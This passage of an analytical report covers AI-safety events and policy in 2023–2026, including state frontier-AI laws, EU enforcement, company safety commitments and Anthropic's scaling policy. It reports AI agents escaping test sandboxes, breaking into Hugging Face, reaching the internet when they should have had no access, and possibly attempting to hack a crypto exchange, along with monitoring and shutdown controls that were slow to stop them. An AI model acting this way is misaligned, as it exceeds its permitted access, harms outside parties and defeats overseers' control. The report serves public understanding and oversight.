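The companies did add safeguards. OpenAI moved riskier work into more isolated sandboxes and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring is a stronger sign of commitment than a two-week pause because OpenAI has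 to keep paying for it.

Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also gave outside testers new rules, including one to instruct models not to use the internet instead of telling them they have no access to it. Anthropic had already done some security work before the incidents. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and for about a month that spring it froze changes to its training exercises while staff repaired them. More than 10% of the exercises had problems. But this effort largely missed the tests that outside companies ran, where the July incidents happened.

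OpenAI's new controls failed on 20 September, when an agent in training that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown did not work. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reported that the agent ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

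Detection had improved a great deal. In July the agents had been online for 11 days before the alarm that led OpenAI to them. The harm was also much smaller, as far as anyone knows. Transluce, a research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when Kahn wrote. OpenAI was still too slow to stop the agent. It disclosed the escape on 25 September and said it would not resume until it had fixed the gap in its network restrictions and tested the system again.

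The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, reportedly without letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The launch came weeks after the institute reported on Mythos 5's misconduct. Anthropic said it was working to expand access. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

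By 18 November, Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI says its new controls delayed its research at great cost, but outsiders cannot tell how much they delayed its model releases without knowing the original schedule. Amodei had asked for a slowdown that applied to everyone, so Anthropic did not break its word by continuing to release models. But its customers and rivals saw no sign that the industry had slowed that autumn.

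### Why this sequence drew so much attention

Fortune (2026) noted that people more senior than Coxon had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023. This time, more people saw it and the political climate had changed. Coxon's post had over 115 million views within a day or so and 175 million by late September. Few warnings about AI have spread so widely, although a view only means that the post appeared on a screen, and far fewer people may have read it.

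The Hugging Face attack was what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that draws attention to a problem. It happened on a specific date to a specific company, and OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. People could understand that the agents had broken into another company without accepting the assumptions about machines that do not exist yet on which arguments about superintelligence depend. The admission was also more believable than a rival's accusation would have been, because it embarrassed OpenAI.

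Insiders have a different advantage, which is that they have seen things outsiders have not. This matters because most people cannot judge a technical claim about AI, so they judge the person who makes it. Coxon also gave up money to speak, and current colleagues agreed in public, which is harder to dismiss than a single resignation. These are reasonable grounds for listening, but they can mislead, because people who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and employees who think the danger is small have little reason to post about it.

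Coxon's posts drew more attention than the incident reports, but the reports contained far more new information about how AI systems behave. The public mainly learned from the posts what some people at the companies believed.

Nobody can say how much of the reaction came from the incidents and how much from the insiders' warnings. Coxon resigned seven weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure and less than two weeks after its full report. The incidents may have made the public more willing to believe insiders, and insiders more willing to speak. Both companies were also preparing to go public, and their models were improving quickly.

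Even the companies' own decisions had mixed causes. OpenAI attributed its first pause to both the Hugging Face attack and signs that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested the pauses were a success for the July letter in which AI employees asked for ways to slow development. The letter may have helped, but OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, two days before it told the public about the attack that prompted the letter.

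Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records, and the search uncovered break-ins that had begun in April. This is the best-documented effect in the sequence of events, though a narrow one. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the break-ins.

Earlier resignations offer a rough comparison. They came with similar warnings but no recent break-in, and those warnings seem to have spread less widely, which suggests the incidents helped Coxon's post spread. But fewer people used AI then, and senior colleagues were less willing to agree in public. Polls could separate the effects of the incidents and the post only if they happened to be taken at the right time. A poll from late August would have captured reactions to the first incidents before Coxon's post, whereas any poll from late September measured the effects of both, along with those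 of Amodei's essay and a president calling the risks a hoax.

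## How governments and legislatures responded

A law binds companies until legislators change it, and courts can fine those that break it, whereas a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Few warnings about catastrophic AI risk have led to laws. California is the best example of how some did, because its legislature tried twice in two years and readers can compare the two texts.

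### California's first attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. He told TechCrunch that people tend to wait for technology to do harm and then wring their hands. Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, the bill specified who should do what. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed it.

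The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a detailed safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its safety plan with those of its rivals.

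The California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened the state's lead in AI (CalChamber 2024). OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on models that others had shared. The version that passed applied this requirement only to copies of a model that the developer controlled, which partly met Li's objection.

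Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was being used for anything risky, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

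Newsom had a point about model size, but it supported a wider law, and his veto left models of every size without one. The bill would also have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027. His complaint about evidence was stronger, because in 2024 the case for catastrophic risk still rested mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests, and experts disagreed about both. But he was also relying on a federal institute for safety guidance, and within four months a new president had changed federal policy.

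### The working group and the second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to study the question: Li, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, but the outside reviewers of the group's draft included Bengio, who had supported it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's findings in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

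The group argued that governments should not act only on harms that have already happened. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. It recommended that policymakers use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as well as evidence of past harm. One comparison was with tobacco companies, which suppressed research on the harm their products did. The group did not accuse AI companies of doing the same, but it thought outsiders should be able to check what the companies told them, an approach it called "trust but verify".

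It also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Much of this evidence came from the developers. The group therefore favoured "evidence-generating policy", rules that produce information for later decisions, such as compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers.

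Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, based on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
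| Safety plan | Must show how the developer will take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Must describe how the developer handles catastrophic risk, with no set standard |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
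| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Liability | State could sue for damages as well as penalties | Penalties only |
| Highest penalty | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing to train. SB 53 caps that penalty at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

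Earlier versions of SB 53 were stronger. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual audits, which would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers had removed the audits by September. The committee's analysis (2025) lists the removal among more than a dozen changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used internally.

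Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would hold every large developer to practices that the leading ones already followed, and that without a law, competition might push them to disclose less. Business groups including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce still wanted changes. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, although the law makes that figure the maximum and ties each fine to the severity of the violation. Their better argument was that the revenue threshold overlooked small companies, which can also build dangerous models. The governor's own experts made the same point about small companies, and both groups cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

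Newsom may have signed SB 53 because he had received the better evidence he asked for, and the working group's leaders praised the new law in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). But SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047, so nobody can tell whether the evidence or the lighter requirements persuaded him. He might have signed SB 53 in 2024, before he had that evidence. The law also still applies only to the largest models, which was his first objection to SB 1047.

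### What California can now find out

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do about them. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework. But developers write their own frameworks and can weaken them later, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The state also receives information that companies used to keep to themselves, including regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Incident reports are a weaker source because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in might still qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but that clause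 excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour and requires signs of a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047's definition suited this case better because it covered critical failures of a developer's controls, and models acting without a user's request, whenever these demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents anyway. If a company reported one only to the state, the public would not see the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

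The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when those employees go to officials or to certain people inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training and posted a warning on X, would probably have met neither condition.

SB 53's biggest weakness may be its computing threshold. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, Anthropic does not have to publish risk assessments for those models. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security therefore also applies to the law he signed. A state department must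 recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains in more detail.

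New York's law kept some features that California's lacks. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can demand further kinds of reports without a new law. However, New York also copied California's definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline won't apply to a break-in that falls outside that definition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

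Illinois revived the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)). He signed it about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack was not yet public when the bill passed. Lawmakers had amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, among others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

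From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest, and that the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Auditors can see unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The audits should reveal much more than a company's own account of whether it followed its rules.

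The auditors will check whether a developer substantially complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Companies hire their financial auditors the same way, and those auditors have sometimes been reluctant to displease a client. The first audits will come two years later than SB 1047 would have required.

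### What local officials thought

Surveys are a better measure than laws of whether officials have changed their minds, because laws depend on votes and bargaining. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected county, city and township officials the same questions before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey had 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

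| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

These are big changes for a single year, and the gap between the parties halved, from 32 percentage points to 16. The survey cannot separate the effect of warnings from that of ChatGPT itself. The pause letter came out two months before the second round began, and the extinction statement during it, but officials had also had six months to try a chatbot or read about one. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events may have contributed.

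Across both rounds, 52% of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. Most of them also wanted government to regulate AI. These positions are compatible, but together they suggest that officials needed expert staff at least as much as more warnings. Local officials have little say over the most advanced models. In California, SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

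### The federal government

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government when they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies had until then shared this information by choice, and the first of them had made voluntary commitments to the White House three months earlier. California later used the same computing threshold.

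Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which directs agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI development (Alston & Bird (2026)). Supporters of this approach argue that regulation would slow American companies and help China. That is a serious argument against expensive rules, but a weaker one against requiring companies to share test results, which costs little compared with training the model. By revoking the order, the government gave up a source of evidence about whether stricter rules were needed.

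Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, which is partly why the states acted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so to override one the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

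Trump's public statements changed several times after the incidents and resignations of 2026. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters). Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

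Trump had moved from dismissing the danger to accepting that some of it needed managing. The warnings may have contributed, but advisers, polls or intelligence reports the public has not seen may have too. None of these statements placed new duties on developers. The task force could matter more than the speeches if companies have to show it their internal records, but by early December there was little public information about its powers.

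Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the closest bill in Congress to the ban that the Future of Life Institute's signatories called for a year earlier.

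The bill includes precursor traits because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed could come too late. *Reason* argues that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. That would be a serious drawback, and it shows how hard it is to legally define a technology that does not exist yet. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The original bill had not become law by early December.

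### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers than any American state. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that level because of its abilities or number of users, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models it has missed. These provisions address much of Newsom's objection to rules based on size alone.

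The Next Web reported in August 2026 that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate may be more useful than the fines, because officials who can test a model do not have to rely on its developer's description.

The 2026 agent incidents are the first big test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

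The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a product goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in which the models escaped. Lawmakers reasonably did not want to burden laboratories whose work affected nobody outside, but the agents in these tests did affect people outside. If these lawyers are right, the Commission can inspect a finished model but may have little power over the testing stage, when the known break-ins happened.

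### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

The purpose of the summits changed in February 2025, when the French hosts called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and public benefit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, but for different reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the statement did not deal well enough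 with national security. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which focused on economic development and wider access to AI.

People who worry about catastrophe can fairly see this as a retreat, since no other regular meeting brought so many governments together to discuss that risk. But most countries do not train frontier models. A government whose citizens cannot use AI in their own language can reasonably make access a priority, and it would have had little reason to attend a summit limited to catastrophic risk.

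None of the summits produced binding rules, but their most useful result is better evidence. The Bletchley meeting led to the international scientific review that Bengio chairs. California's working group relied heavily on that review when it assessed the risks. Britain also set up a permanent institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test models, but British law does not require developers to give it early access.

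## Company promises compared with company conduct

Most of AI companies' safety commitments are still voluntary, and even the new state laws mostly require companies to publish and follow rules they write themselves. Several groups of researchers have tried to check whether companies keep their commitments, usually without access to internal information.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises.

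*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

In the seventh commitment, for example, companies agreed to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers wrote a test for each of these, worth one point. To pass the trust and safety test, a company had to say publicly that it had such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had enough resources or the authority to act. The researchers then searched the company's own publications for evidence, partly with an AI search tool. Anthropic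 got points for safety research and protecting children but not for the other two, so it scored 50% on this commitment. It got 22 points on the other seven commitments, for a total of 24 out of 30, or 80%.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them before the whole team discussed the rest. They would have agreed on about half by scoring at random, so the scores involved a lot of judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

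A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any, so a company with a low score may have kept its word quietly. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company has good reason not to describe how it guards its most valuable files. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, so companies can evidently disclose something. (The paper also gives this average as 23%, because its table awards Palantir full marks while its text lists Palantir among the zeros.)

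Some of the points were too easy to get. The average score for labelling synthetic audio and images was 92%, but half of the 16 companies did not make models that produce either and mostly got the points anyway. All 16 got a point for belonging to the same government consortium.

The evidence ends in December 2024, so the scores do not cover the companies' conduct around the 2026 agent incidents. They also cannot show what the companies would have done without promising. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but it would want to tell customers that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. To measure the effect of the promises, researchers would need to compare the companies' conduct before and after signing,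 ideally alongside that of similar companies that never signed.

Later scorecards measured different things and also found large gaps between companies. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, and failed two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. In the December edition, OpenAI also got a C+, again the highest grade. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose what the index would cover, so companies can fairly question its priorities. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shares some researchers with the White House study, scores how much developers disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the questions also changed, so the drop may overstate how much less open the companies became.

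### What companies say when something goes wrong

Two studies from 2026 started from AI incidents instead of promises. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), the researchers took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article, and used language models to extract how organisations and others had responded. They began with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, such as testing and oversight. Many of the responses in the news did not fit it, so they added four categories:

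- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

Depending on the database, 77% to 81% of classifiable entries included at least one response from the new categories. These percentages also count lawsuits and restrictions, so they don't measure the rate of denial.

Popchanovska and colleagues separate denial from safety measures because denying an accusation protects a company's reputation without reducing the hazard, and can delay information that regulators and courts need. This reasoning is sound when the accusation is true, but a company that did nothing wrong should deny it, and the researchers did not judge who was right. They also did not check whether organisations carried out the responses they announced, or whether those responses worked.

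Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks to investors, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,901 AI incidents against the filings of the companies that provided or used the systems involved.

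| When filings disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In their filings, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. Two incidents in November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet had disclosed. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk that it had not disclosed.

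These omissions were not necessarily illegal. The duty to disclose is to investors, and a Turkish newspaper's lost readers may cost Alphabet very little. Allmendinger and colleagues want either a duty to disclose harm to other people or authorities that make companies pay for that harm. As some evidence that disclosure can change conduct, they cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

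The 50% figure depends on how closely a filing must match an incident. The researchers used language models to sort filings and incidents into 24 types of risk, and two people who checked 94 of the matches accepted 89. If a company got credit for mentioning any harm from AI, 26% of the incidents would still have no match. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI, from which an investor could have learned little about what was coming. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

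Both studies depend on databases built largely from news reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rising incident count can mean more danger, more use of AI or more press attention. They could separate these better for self-driving cars in California, because companies there must report collisions and there are records of miles driven. Without similar figures for chatbots and agents, nobody can use these databases to tell which developer's products are safer.

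### Promises that became expensive

A company can easily keep a promise that never conflicts with sales or speed. OpenAI had promised that its nonprofit board would put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board did not say that any model was dangerous. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving.

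Many people later described the dispute as one between safety and speed. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had not removed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she was right, the dispute over his candour was partly about safety, even though the board had not acted to stop a particular model. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out once the staff and the main investor opposed them.

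Anthropic had made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a safety framework that set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

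On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **The tests were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results.
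- **Governments had moved slowly.** American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of AI safety had made little headway at the federal level.
- **One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements.** The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Competition was behind all of this. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME much the same reason.

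The first reason explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade others, but Anthropic had already acted alone despite ambiguity. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons without being certain it needed them, and it says the burden was reasonable. The third reason is stronger, because a company cannot keep building while following a rule that requires the impossible. But a pause commitment is meant for that situation. In 2023 Anthropic hoped governments would be helping by the time it reached those levels. When they weren't, it changed the rule instead of preparing to stop.

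The argument from competition could be right, but only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it and stays that way under the same pressure that led it to drop the pause. Any developer can claim to be more careful than its rivals. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

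According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word by withdrawing its pause commitment. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it did so openly and gave reasons, before the old rules had forced a pause. That is better than secretly ignoring a rule. Still, people who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the commitment had relied on something the company withdrew before it became a burden.

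Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's release. California, New York and the European Union later drew on such frameworks in their rules.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also calls for a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders must review in some circumstances. Anthropic lists three more versions between April and May 2026, and another took effect in July. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy first has to work out which version applied, though frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly.

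OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is a better example of a case where a framework may have constrained a company. OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause. One was that Astra might reach the framework's "critical" level for hacking, and X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) describes the model as having already crossed it. But the other was the attack on Hugging Face, which might have been enough to cause the pause without any framework.

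### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One threshold in Anthropic's revised policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The condition that turned out to matter, set out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), requires Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

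Doubling progress takes far more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, four times the labour with the same computing power gives only twice the improvement.
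3. Labour therefore has to speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.

Cotra thinks the current figure may be closer to ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up, but calls this very uncertain. Cotra works at METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's research, but did not take part in that examination.

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. The February report relied on a small survey of how staff used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that came out later. Outside review is useful in a case like this even when the company is right, because the same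 weak reasoning could support a wrong conclusion next time.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that the company might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed that it was so close to 2.

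The evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers who worked on the question at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

METR published a broader assessment the same day, 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate was uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

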